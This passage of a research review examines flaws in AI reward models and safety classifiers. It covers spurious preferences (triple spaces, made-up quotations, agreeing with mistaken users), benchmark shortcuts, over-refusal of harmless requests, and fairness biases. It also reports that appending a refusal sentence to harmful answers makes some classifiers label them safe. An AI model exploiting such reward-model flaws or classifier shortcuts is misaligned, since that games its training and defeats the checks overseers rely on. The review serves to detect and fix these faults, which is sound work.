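The search produced 17 candidates for Skywork-Llama-8B across 20 topics, and 10 of them passed a final statistical test for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics, which the search found by chance. One sampled answer contained a typo, which led to the suggestion that the reward model rewarded spelling mistakes. It did not, but the search went on to test variations of that suggestion, first repeated words, then extra spaces, then triple spaces. The preference for triple spaces also appeared in most of the other topics where users wanted a conversational answer in plain text.

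A more worrying result is that the reward model favoured answers with a made-up quotation from an official when users asked about events that had never happened. Adding false but plausible details to answers raised their scores by an average of 2.52 points, while the judge preferred the false version only 16% of the time. On questions about unethical behaviour, the reward model favoured answers that described the mistakes that get people caught.

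Some of the 10 are debatable, such as suggesting that a person distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional. Many people might want an assistant to do that, and the judge's preference against it may reflect the judge's own bias. The search is therefore more useful for finding possible faults than for confirming them. It can also easily miss a feature that never appears in the first set of answers.

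*RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a similar approach with much less data. It used 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and identified six possible biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

### Rewording an answer

A more general test is to reword the input without changing which answer is better. A reliable reward model should keep the same ranking. *reWordBench* (2025) applies this test to existing benchmarks and reports that even minor changes greatly reduced the accuracy of leading reward models, in some cases to well below chance. A model choosing at random between two answers would be right about half the time, so a lower score means the new wording systematically pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

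Not every transformation in reWordBench preserves meaning perfectly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the benchmark's 28 transformations, which include turning text into speech and transcribing it back. Transcription errors could make a good answer worse, and a lower score would then be correct.

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used simpler edits that changed the formatting, tone or wordiness of preferred answers by fixed rules. They checked that mathematical answers kept their numbers. Several kinds of edit greatly changed the score margin, and some reversed the ranking. The researchers acknowledge that even these edits may occasionally remove useful information.

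They also report results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The more elaborate answer is the correct one in Easy comparisons and the incorrect one in Hard comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter reward model that Liu and colleagues trained with the Bradley-Terry loss was 91.3% accurate on Easy comparisons and 41.3% on Hard ones. An earlier Skywork model built on Llama scored 89.0% and 46.6%, so both models did worse on Hard comparisons than the 50% expected from random guessing.

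### How a benchmark can reward a shortcut

A benchmark can miss a shortcut in three ways. If it shares prompts with the training data, a reward model can do well by remembering what won in training. If the same chat models wrote the answers in both, a reward model that has learned to recognise their styles can also do well. And if a surface feature predicts the benchmark's labels, any model that has learned to use that feature scores higher. Held-out pairs from the PRISM dataset, for example, would do little to expose a preference for popular chat models.

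#### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 uses newly collected prompts to reduce the first of these problems, and reward models score much lower on it than on the original. Liu and colleagues give results for three reward models on both versions. Some of the drop comes from the format, because a prompt can now have several rejected answers, and the reward model must score the preferred answer above all of them. If a model gets 93.8% of single comparisons right, its chance of getting three independent ones right is 0.938³, or 82.5%. The table includes this estimate.

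| Reward model | RewardBench | Expected with three rejected answers | RewardBench 2 | Safety, RewardBench | Safety, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 93.8% | 82.5% | 75.8% | 91.9% | 94.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (earlier version) | 92.5% | 79.1% | 73.1% | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| URM-Llama-8B | 92.9% | 80.2% | 73.9% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

By this estimate, the format accounts for about two-thirds of the fall, leaving 6 or 7 points unexplained. The format would account for less if a model's errors tend to cluster on the same prompts. The rest could come from unfamiliar prompts, harder questions or both, so the fall is consistent with overfitting to the old benchmark but does not prove it.

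Safety scores rose slightly while overall scores fell by almost 20 points. An analysis of RewardBench 2 itself suggests one possible reason.

#### Surface cues in RewardBench 2

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for surface features that predict which answer the benchmark labels as preferred. They had a language model suggest patterns and write each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false. They ran the code on every example in the benchmark's six parts and kept only patterns that predicted the labels in two separate portions of the data.

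The strongest pattern was in the Safety part, where apologetic refusals predicted the label correctly essentially every time they appeared (a precision of 1.00). A refusal may well be the right answer to a dangerous request, but a reward model that recognised only the apology would get these examples right without detecting whether the request was dangerous.

In the Focus part, which tests whether an answer keeps to the question, rejected answers tended to be longer and more heavily formatted, so this part favours reward models that penalise length, as the four newer models did in Fein and colleagues' maths test. Overcorrecting for length could improve a benchmark score. Headings predicted the labels in the Factuality part, and a teacherly opening predicted them in Math. In Precise IF, which tests whether an answer follows exact instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. Ravuru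 and Srivastava caution that this part may still contain cues their method can't express.

They did not test whether any reward model uses these cues, and models can differ in how many they use. In their experiments on other tasks, the text classifier BERT relied on 9 of 10 cues they found in one dataset, while RoBERTa, a related classifier, relied on 6. The analysis shows that a reward model could score points on RewardBench 2 through shortcuts, but not how many points the leading models score that way.

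#### What an average hides

Averages can hide a shortcut even when a benchmark includes cases where it fails. Suppose a reward model is 70% accurate on 95% of cases and 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 50% = 66.5% + 2.5% = 69%

A model with no such weakness would score 70%, and one that got all the difficult cases wrong would still score 66.5%. On a benchmark of 3,000 pairs, about the size of the original RewardBench, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so a difference of one point could easily be chance.

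In Fein and colleagues' correction experiments, removing the length direction from the Ai2 model raised its accuracy on long maths answers from 56.2% to 75.5%, but its RewardBench 2 score fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. The same correction raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy on long answers from 71.0% to 81.4%, and its RewardBench 2 score stayed at 85.4%. Fein and colleagues cite the small changes in benchmark scores as evidence that the correction does little harm. But a developer who compared the versions only on RewardBench 2 would have seen no reason to choose the less biased one.

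Benchmarks can avoid this problem by reporting accuracy separately for cases where a shortcut fails, as RM-Bench does with its Hard comparisons. This works only for shortcuts that the benchmark's designers thought of.

### Is the training data to blame?

Some of these faults shrink when developers improve the data. *Patterning in Practice* lists accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons as 86.5% for Skywork-Llama-8B and 49.3% for its predecessor, both discriminative reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A version trained on 40 million preference pairs reached 93.5%. The discriminative design stayed the same, so better and more plentiful data probably explain much of the improvement, which is the best evidence against blaming discriminative training itself.

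Data cannot be the only factor, because other models in the same series scored much lower. The one built on Qwen3-8B scored 70.1%, and the one built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 57.8%. The improvement was also uneven, since Skywork-Llama-8B does well on Hard comparisons but still penalises hedged answers, favours answers that agree with mistaken users in 31% of cases, and rewards triple spaces.

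Curators can correct only the biases they look for. The developers of OffsetBias trained FsfairX further on data designed to counter several known biases, but not format bias. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the resulting model had a weaker preference for bold type, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Faults can also spread between reward models through shared data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which examines social bias, notes that the model in its group with the highest score on the original RewardBench was trained on pairs derived from a Skywork dataset.

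To separate the effect of the data from that of the training method, researchers would have to train discriminative, implicit and generative models on the same pairs and give them all the same tests. Zhang and colleagues compared all three types, but the models had been trained on different data. Their experiment with lists does show how precisely the data would have to be curated.

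## Whether reward models judge safety consistently

The fifth premise is that safe and fair judgement depends on how a reward model handles exceptions to its general rules, such as requests that an assistant should refuse. Verhoeven and colleagues' small reward models did worse on pairs where people had preferred a refusal, but the PRISM dataset contains few such pairs. A reward model trained on more of them could have learned a general rule for when to refuse.

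### What consistency requires

A reward model judges safety consistently if its choice between two answers changes with relevant context, such as what the user plans to do, but not with irrelevant features, such as length or formatting. A reward model that always prefers refusal is unaffected by irrelevant features, but it isn't consistent because its choice doesn't change with relevant context either.

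Suppose one user asks how to kill an enemy in a video game and another asks how to make a bomb. For each request, the reward model compares a compliant answer with a refusal. The table shows what four simple rules would do.

| Rule | Enemy in a video game | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Reward compliance | Right | Wrong |
| Reward refusal | Wrong | Right |
| Reward refusal if the request sounds violent | Wrong | Right |
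| Reward refusal if complying could do serious harm | Right | Right |

Adding a separate score for the request doesn't rescue the first two rules. Suppose the reward model computes

score = value of the request + value of the type of answer

The value of the request cancels out of the score margin, so for both users the margin is the value of compliance minus the value of refusal. The reward model therefore gets one of the two requests wrong, whatever those values are. To get both right, it needs a term that depends on the request and the answer together, such as a bonus for refusal that applies only when the request is dangerous.

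A neural reward model can learn such a term because it reads the request and the answer together. But if the compliant answer is preferred in nearly all the training pairs, the model could memorise the exceptions instead, as in the 100-pair example.

We also need to separate a general tendency to refuse from the ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) makes this distinction for chat models. Making a model more or less likely to refuse overall improves its results on one kind of request but worsens them on the other, whereas telling the two kinds apart more accurately can improve both.

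### RM-Bench's safety pairs

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) divides its safety prompts into 157 harmless ones that an assistant should answer and 284 that it should refuse. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, which *RewardAnything* (2025) describes as a test of whether chat models refuse safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. One example is a question about how to bomb an enemy base in the game Battlefield 3.

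GPT-4o wrote a helpful answer to each harmless prompt and then, when told to be overcautious, a refusal. It also wrote the refusals to the harmful prompts, while an uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful answers. Every answer comes in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), so each prompt yields nine comparisons. The right answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in Easy comparisons, equally elaborate in Normal ones and less elaborate in Hard ones.

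The table gives the accuracy of two reward models from the original study and a recent one from *Patterning in Practice*, which trained Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork preference data five times and averaged the results.

| Reward model | Harmless: Easy | Harmless: Normal | Harmless: Hard | Harmful: Easy | Harmful: Normal | Harmful: Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 96.8% | 92.8% | 57.5% | 97.8% | 94.6% | 93.0% |
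| Skywork-Llama-8B (earlier version) | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

All three reward models usually tell the two kinds of request apart, which they could not do if they always preferred compliance or always preferred refusal. They are worse at ignoring style. Given a short, helpful answer and a long refusal, the Gemma model wrongly picks the refusal about a quarter of the time.

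These averages also limit the share of prompts that the Gemma model can have judged correctly in all nine comparisons. For harmless prompts, the share is at most 74.9%, the model's accuracy on Hard comparisons. For harmful prompts, it is between 83.8% and 96.9%. The error rates for the nine comparisons on harmful prompts add up to 16.2%, so the share would be 83.8% if no two errors fell on the same prompt, and higher otherwise.

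The harmful prompts may be easier than they seem, because GPT-4o wrote the refusals and the uncensored Llama wrote the other answers. Elsewhere in RM-Bench, the same model wrote both answers. A reward model that simply preferred GPT-4o's style would choose the refusal for every harmful prompt. That preference would not help with the harmless prompts, where GPT-4o wrote both answers.

Results also depend on which harmful prompts a benchmark includes. On the original RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues found that FsfairX chose the refusal for 97.4% of the harmful XSTest prompts but only 61.8% of the prompts from Do-Not-Answer, another collection. Several other reward models showed a similar gap. RM-Bench's harmful prompts include some from Do-Not-Answer, yet FsfairX did well on them overall. One possible explanation is that RM-Bench's harmful answers, which come from an uncensored model, are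 blatantly harmful, while RewardBench includes milder answers that are harder to reject. If so, some of the errors on Do-Not-Answer may come from debatable labels.

### How training data shift the balance

Liu, Yao and colleagues also tested reward models from the Tulu series that share a design but learned from different data. Each has 13 billion parameters and was trained on a sample of 60,000 pairs. The table shows three of them. StackExchange contains votes on answers at a question-and-answer site, and Chatbot Arena is the former name of LMArena.

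| Training data | Harmless: Normal | Harmful: Normal | Average of the two | Harmful: Easy | Harmful: Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 67.3% | 90.1% | 78.7% | 89.2% | 88.3% |
| StackExchange | 89.2% | 49.2% | 69.2% | 86.2% | 16.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 76.9% | 45.5% | 61.2% | 87.1% | 8.3% |

A reward model that always preferred refusal, or always compliance, would average 50%. All three models do better than that, but the HH-RLHF model favours refusal and the other two favour compliance. This fits the finding by Movva and colleagues that the labels in HH-RLHF and LMArena show opposite preferences about refusal. The datasets also differ in other ways, so these preferences may not be the only cause.

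The last two columns show that the Chatbot Arena model did not meet the first condition, because its choice depended more on how elaborate a response was than on whether it was harmful. It chose the refusal 87.1% of the time when the refusal was more elaborate, but 8.3% of the time when the harmful answer was.

Skywork's data contain more evidence about when to refuse. In the 74,508 pairs that *Patterning in Practice* analyses, a search for typical refusal phrases found 2,384 where only the preferred answer was a refusal and 3,466 where only the rejected answer was. A reward model that always favoured compliance would rank only 59% of these 5,850 pairs correctly, so training on them is more likely to make a model's scores depend on the request.

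Even so, a small group of training pairs can have a large effect. The researchers changed the weights of the training pairs to make the Gemma model less dependent on elaborate styles. Its overall accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, but its accuracy on Easy comparisons for harmless safety prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. On these prompts, the model often preferred a short refusal to a long, helpful answer.

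The researchers traced much of this fall to 2,112 training pairs, under 3% of the total, in which an answer had beaten a refusal at most half as long. The new weights had reduced the influence of these pairs and reversed the labels of about 27% of them. When the researchers restored the pairs' normal weight, the fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3. This shows that a correction for length can damage safety judgement if it treats long, helpful answers like any other long answers. It doesn't prove that the original model relied on length to judge harmless requests, because the reversed labels trained the new model to prefer refusals.

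### Which kind of refusal is best?

RM-Bench covers only whether an assistant should comply. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared how users and reward models rate different ways of refusing. They recruited 480 people in the United States to play users with harmless or malicious motives. For example, someone asking how to recover deleted messages might be helping a relative or trying to expose another person's private conversations.

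The participants saw answers in five styles. The table shows how much each kind of refusal changed their average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with full compliance.

| Style | What the answer does | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaboration | −3.45 | −2.36 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | −2.68 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
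| Redirection | Declines but offers related information | −2.74 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable details | −1.41 | −0.62 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance was the least unpopular of the four. Zheng and colleagues then scored all five styles with five reward models and a GPT-4o judge. They used 45 harmless-looking requests like those in the user study, and 440 from CASE-Bench, a collection of harmful-sounding requests that may be harmless in context. Each request appeared once with no stated motive, once with a harmless motive and once with a malicious one.

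For the harmless-looking requests, most of the reward models shifted from full or partial compliance towards direct or explained refusals when the motive was malicious. This is good evidence that they can meet the second condition, but the test stated the motive openly, and someone who wants to read another person's messages has good reason to hide that.

The reward models disagreed about the requests that sounded harmful. QRM-Gemma and a model from the Tulu series ranked full compliance highest whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. An assistant's behaviour could therefore depend on which reward model its developers chose.

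Reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest among refusal styles, even though users preferred it. But this doesn't show that the reward models were wrong. Users also liked full compliance with malicious requests, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. And Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as deliberately vague or incomplete, with no explicit statement of refusal. A reward model could reasonably give a higher score to a refusal that is open about what it leaves out. Researchers could test whether people would still prefer partial compliance by telling them that the vagueness was deliberate and asking them to rate it again.

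### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

A model may also learn to detect the wording of a refusal but not whether the rest of the answer is safe. The best evidence comes from safety classifiers, which developers use to label and filter harmful content. Unlike reward models, these classifiers assign a category to a request or an answer and don't learn from comparisons.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the training data for some of these classifiers. One dataset contained 21,286 answers to harmful requests. About half were refusals, all labelled "unharmful". A classifier could therefore learn that refusal wording always means an answer is safe. That rule fails when an answer contains refusal wording but provides harmful instructions anyway.

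The researchers tested nine classifiers by adding a refusal sentence to harmful answers without changing anything else. For the worst-affected classifier, at least one of three refusal sentences changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful in 37.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% for three control sentences that did not refuse. For two classifiers trained on more varied safe answers, including explanations and offers of other help, refusal sentences changed the verdict in about 5% of cases, little more than control sentences did. The classifiers also differ in other ways, but this pattern is consistent with the shortcut coming from the training data.

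Feng and colleagues also reduced the effect without retraining by suppressing a small set of internal components. Across seven classifiers, the average rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the classifiers recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before. The shortcut therefore seems partly separable from the ability to recognise genuine refusals.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a related problem in chat models, which were more likely to refuse harmless requests when their safety-training answers included an explicit refusal. When the answers gave only the reasons for refusing, the models made this mistake less often and remained about as safe.

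Reward models can learn this shortcut in the same way. If refusals are nearly always preferred when a request is harmful, refusal wording predicts the label, and a model can lower its Bradley-Terry loss by relying on it. Preference data can weaken this pattern by including harmless requests for which the refusal is rejected, as Skywork's do. Those pairs teach a reward model to consider the request, but it could still treat refusal wording as proof of safety whenever the request is harmful.

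RM-Bench would not expose that narrower shortcut, because its harmful answers don't contain false refusals. Ravuru and Srivastava's finding that apologetic refusals predict the right answer in RewardBench 2's Safety part raises the same concern. A direct test would add a refusal sentence to a harmful answer, as Feng and colleagues did, and check whether a reward model then scores that answer above a genuine refusal. We can't infer how often this would happen from the percentages for classifiers.

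### How accurate would a reward model need to be?

Despite these criticisms, leading reward models judge safety far better than chance. The earlier Skywork-Llama-8B averaged 95.7% on RM-Bench's safety prompts, compared with 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code. This counts against the strongest version of the fifth premise, because reward models that could only memorise refusals one by one would not do so well on new pairs. With enough examples, a reward model can learn a general rule that favours refusing plainly dangerous requests. The remaining exceptions are harder cases, such as a harmless request that sounds alarming or a harmful answer that looks like a refusal.

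Whether 95.7% is enough depends on how serious the errors are. If an assistant were trained on 2,000 dangerous prompts and 5,000 harmless ones that sound alarming, the Gemma reward model, at its accuracy on Normal comparisons, would score the harmful answer higher on 28 of the dangerous prompts and the refusal higher on 390 of the harmless ones. If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, the 28 errors do about seven times as much damage as the 390. For the damage to be equal, the reward model's accuracy on dangerous prompts would have to rise from 98.6% to about 99.8%.

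The assistant also produces many different answers during training, which gives it more chances to find one that the reward model misjudges. If each harmful answer had an independent 1.4% chance of outscoring the refusal, the chance that at least one of 64 would do so is

1 − 0.986^64 = 0.59, or 59%

Keeping this chance below 1% would require an error rate of no more than about 0.016% per answer. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a reward model that rejects one harmful answer will probably reject similar ones, so it overstates the risk for many prompts. It still shows why accuracy on a single pair is a poor guide to safety during training.

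Current benchmarks are too small to confirm error rates this low. Even if a reward model made no mistakes on 284 harmful prompts, its true error rate could be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without an error, and 0.01% would take about 30,000. Testing the same prompt in nine styles helps find inconsistencies, but it doesn't provide nine independent prompts. Even a large random sample would be of little use for estimating the error rate when users deliberately search for requests that the assistant mishandles.

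Developers can rely less on a reward model's judgement of context by supplying some of the context themselves. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the researchers take prompts they have already classed as harmless and average the newer Skywork-Llama-8B's score with a score from GPT-5-mini, a separate judge that penalises refusals. The reward model no longer has to work out that the request is harmless, but the researchers' classification has to be right. The judge's instructions also define a refusal by phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that", so a vague answer that leaves out what the user needs could escape the penalty.

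## Whether reward models judge fairly

The fifth premise also applies to fairness. A rule that fits most raters can fail for a group with different preferences or a different way of writing. That group's preference pairs are exceptions to the rule, much like requests that an assistant should refuse. Fairness is harder to test than safety because researchers use the word in at least four senses, and a reward model can be fair in one sense and unfair in another.

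### Four meanings of fairness

| Meaning | What a fair reward model does | A model that fails only this test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average reward | Gives each group's answers the same average score | Adds five points to every answer about farming |
| Equal accuracy | Predicts each group's preferences equally well | Favours short answers, which most people like but one group doesn't |
| Unchanged scores | Gives the same score when only a group marker changes, such as "he" or "she" | Adds a point to any answer that begins "I am a woman" |
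| No reward for stereotypes | Doesn't score a stereotype above an alternative that fits equally well | Gives dramatic sentences higher scores, whoever they describe |

The farming bonus raises the average score of answers to rural users, but it cancels out of every score margin, so the model's accuracy stays the same. The model that favours short answers gives the same scores with or without a group marker, but it predicts one group's preferences badly.

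An example from StereoSet, a standard test of stereotyping, illustrates the last row. The test gives the sentence "My professor is a Hispanic man" and two continuations, "He came here illegally" and "He is a legal citizen". A model that favours drama would choose the first. It would also choose the first for a Swedish professor, so it would pass a test that changed only the nationality while still rewarding the stereotype.

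*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) formally defines a reward model as equally accurate if its probability of ranking a pair correctly does not depend on the demographic group. A looser version allows differences between groups if another, permitted attribute accounts for them.

### Equal average reward

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) argues for comparing average scores between groups. Changing a group marker tests fairness only for people who ask identical questions and say which group they belong to, and real users often do neither. A model can also pass such a test just by ignoring the markers.

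To compare groups that ask different questions, Song and colleagues needed answers of equal quality to those questions. They used abstracts of papers from the preprint repository arXiv, 2,000 from each of eight fields, so the groups were physicists, economists and other researchers. Each prompt asked for an abstract to go with a title, and the reward model scored the real one. For each of the eight reward models tested, average scores differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields.

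This probably doesn't show unfairness. The abstracts may not be equally good answers to the prompts, even though experts wrote them all, because titles in some fields may reveal more about a paper than titles in others. A more basic problem is that adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. A developer could therefore subtract each field's average from the scores in that field and make the model perfectly fair by this definition, without changing the ranking of any two answers to the same prompt.

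The same freedom to add a constant to every score undermines the finding that better reward models are fairer. Song and colleagues divided the largest gap between two fields by the model's overall average score. The two models that ranked highest on RewardBench had the smallest relative gaps, 9.8% for ArmoRM and 12.5% for Nemotron-4-340B, while one Tulu model reached 263%. But if a model gives two fields averages of 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the overall average. Adding 10 to every score leaves the gap at 1 but reduces it to 8.7% of the average. Song and colleagues also report a statistic that doesn't change when a constant is added. It compares the differences between fields with the variation within them. By that measure, ArmoRM still had the smallest differences, but Nemotron had the second largest.

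Average scores can matter when developers compare answers to different prompts. In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF. Preferred answers in the harmlessness data scored an average of −4.15, below the −2.26 for *rejected* answers in the helpfulness data. If a developer pooled these answers and kept the highest-scoring ones for further training, most would come from the helpfulness data. Choosing the best answer to each prompt would avoid this.

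### Changing only the group marker

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put "I am a woman." in front of one copy of an answer and "I am a man." in front of another, then checked which copy a reward model scored higher. They had trained the model, based on Llama 2 7B, on Reddit users' votes on answers to legal questions. The copy with "I am a woman." scored higher about 90% of the time. In the same test with race, the copy with "I am black." scored higher than the one with "I am white." about 79% of the time.

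Part of this effect comes from adding any personal statement, because an answer that began with "I am a man." beat the same answer without it 93% of the time. But that can't explain the difference between the two genders.

The experiment also shows that a model can fail this test and still be accurate. When both answers in a pair began with the same statement, the model's accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of its usual 79%. Accuracy rose to 85% when "I am a woman." came before the answer that voters had preferred and "I am a man." before the other, and fell to 70% when the statements were swapped.

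Kumar and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in seven language models that they trained on the same legal data, which suggests that the data caused it. But people rarely begin an answer this way. Kumar and colleagues' reward models also read both answers at once, whereas the usual discriminative model scores each one alone.

A score should sometimes change when a marker changes. A user who mentions being a woman when asking about the symptoms of a heart attack may need a different answer. Kumar and colleagues accept that sensitivity to a marker isn't always a problem. Sensitivity is easiest to call unfair when the marker describes the writer of the answer and has no bearing on the advice.

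### Accuracy on African American Language

A user's dialect can affect a reward model's scores even if the user never mentions a group. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared African American Language, a variety of English that Black people speak in the United States and Canada, with what they call White Mainstream English. They removed programming questions from the original RewardBench, which left 1,843 examples, and translated the prompts and answers into African American Language using rules for grammar and spelling. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

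All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the translated examples. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 points, with an average of 4, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. For the question about the PIN, one model gave the higher score to a refusal in mainstream English but to an answer that gave a PIN in the translation. For another model, the higher score moved from an answer that recommended seeing a health professional to one that offered to interpret the user's blood test.

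Some of the drop may have nothing to do with dialect. Speakers of African American Language rated text produced by the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, and *reWordBench* found that reward models lose accuracy under many small changes of wording. Researchers could test this by making equally unusual spelling changes that belong to no dialect. If accuracy fell just as far, the cause would be a general weakness with unfamiliar text, though it would still harm people who write in the dialect.

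Text written by people gave a less consistent result. Mire and colleagues had 17 reward models score the same content in both varieties. In the translated examples, all 17 scored mainstream English higher. The researchers then used 2,365 texts in African American Language, mostly tweets, and mainstream versions by human translators. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the African American Language texts higher, and two showed no significant difference. This test has weaknesses too, because the tweets had no prompts and don't resemble an assistant's answers. It still gives a reason to doubt that reward models penalise the dialect in general.

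The models gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language. Some users may prefer such answers. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used standard English as more trustworthy than one that used African American Language.

This experiment took its labels from the original benchmark, so it measures a reward model's accuracy on a group's dialect rather than how well the model predicts the group's preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues found lower accuracy for the second recruitment wave, and their result is closer to the definition because it concerned participants' own choices.

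### Stereotypes that cancel out

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez converted existing tests of bias, safety and morality into preference pairs and used them to test 27 models. They studied five in depth, all separate scorers that did well on the original RewardBench.

The five models did well on tests with labelled right answers, scoring 84–92% on safety and 88–95% on everyday moral norms. Of the five safety categories, discrimination was the weakest for four of the models, which scored 76–86% on it but at least 90% on information hazards such as leaks of personal data. The discrimination category has only 161 pairs, so its scores have a standard error of about 3 points, and two of the four models did only about a point better on their next-weakest category.

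The results on StereoSet were less even. The table shows how often each model preferred the continuation that goes against the stereotype, as percentages converted from the original log-odds.

| Reward model | All pairs | Gender | Occupation | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B (earlier version) | 49% | 36% | 42% | 57% | 60% |
| ArmoRM | 46% | 33% | 39% | 54% | 54% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 47% | 37% | 39% | 56% | 56% |
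| InternLM2-7B | 59% | 48% | 52% | 67% | 67% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 45% | 36% | 40% | 50% | 58% |

Skywork-Llama-8B favors stereotypes about gender and occupation but disfavors those about race and religion. These preferences cancel out, so the model looks neutral when all pairs are combined. Only 78 pairs are about religion, so InternLM2-7B's result is the only statistically significant one in that column.

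The wider group of models gives better evidence of the split. Of the eight with RewardBench scores above 84, seven leaned against both racial and religious stereotypes, but all eight leaned towards gender stereotypes. Among 16 separate scorers, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 occupational ones, while none significantly preferred the opposite in either category.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce some stereotypes but not others. The sentences about different stereotypes may also differ in kind. A reward model that scores plausibility will give a higher score to a stereotype about an occupation if the stereotype is the more likely description.

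#### Tests that disagree

Another test, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in sentences such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash." Skywork-Llama-8B scored the female version higher in 27% of pairs, and Eurus-RM-7B did so in 65%. ArmoRM was almost even at 51%, although its scores favored gender stereotypes most strongly on StereoSet. An even split doesn't rule out stereotyping, because a model could score "she" higher for nurses and "he" higher for surgeons.

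These results are also sensitive to small technical choices. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence raised Skywork-Llama-8B's figure from 27% to 39%. Running the same inputs with a different batch size changed 2–20% of decisions on WinoGender, depending on the model.

The format of the prompt also explains much of InternLM2-7B's behaviour. It seemed the least biased of the five on StereoSet, but it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotype in 56% of pairs, compared with 5–13% for the others. That would be a poor way to avoid stereotypes, since an assistant has to stay on topic. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez told the model to continue the text, it chose the irrelevant sentence only 13% of the time. Its preference for continuations that go against stereotypes also fell, from 59% to 45%.

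They give a similar warning about ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. Its utilitarianism questions ask which of two situations is more pleasant. The five reward models were first given the prompt "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?" and rated each situation as if it were the answer. Their accuracy was 42–56%. When the prompt instead asked for a description of a pleasant situation, accuracy on the standard questions rose to 69–79%.

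INF-ORM-70B scored below 50% on questions about common-sense morality, but this was not evidence of poor moral judgement. The questions used pairs of stories, and about half of the pairs matched unrelated stories by mistake. With properly matched pairs and a clearer prompt, the model's accuracy on the standard questions was 99.6%.

#### What a benchmark score predicts

Across 24 models with published RewardBench scores, the benchmark score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on the labelled tests of safety, moral norms and ethics. Its correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37. This is weak evidence that better reward models stereotype more, because the correlation isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07) and comes from mixing two types of model. Chat models trained with DPO had lower benchmark scores and little preference for or against gender stereotypes,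 while separate scorers preferred stereotypes whether their benchmark scores were high or low. Among the 13 separate scorers alone, the correlation was 0.18, which is consistent with no relationship.

A result near zero doesn't necessarily mean the DPO models are fair, since several of them also preferred irrelevant sentences. Among separate scorers, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.48 and was no longer significant. RewardBench therefore gives some information about general competence in social judgement, but very little about gender bias.

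### Whose opinions do the scores match?

Many questions about politics and society have no right answer, so researchers can ask whose answers a reward model favours. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and converted their scores for the options into percentages. Elle then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups, rating the match from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). A similar comparison used participants in the PRISM dataset.

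The match varied more between reward models than between groups. For all PRISM participants together, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the models ranked the groups similarly in the American surveys, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the South with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

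The similar order could come partly from the method. Suppose a reward model has learned nothing about politics and gives all options nearly the same score. Its percentages will be nearly equal, so it will match an evenly divided group better than a united one. If people with strong ideologies agree more among themselves, any such model will match them poorly. Most of Elle's models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

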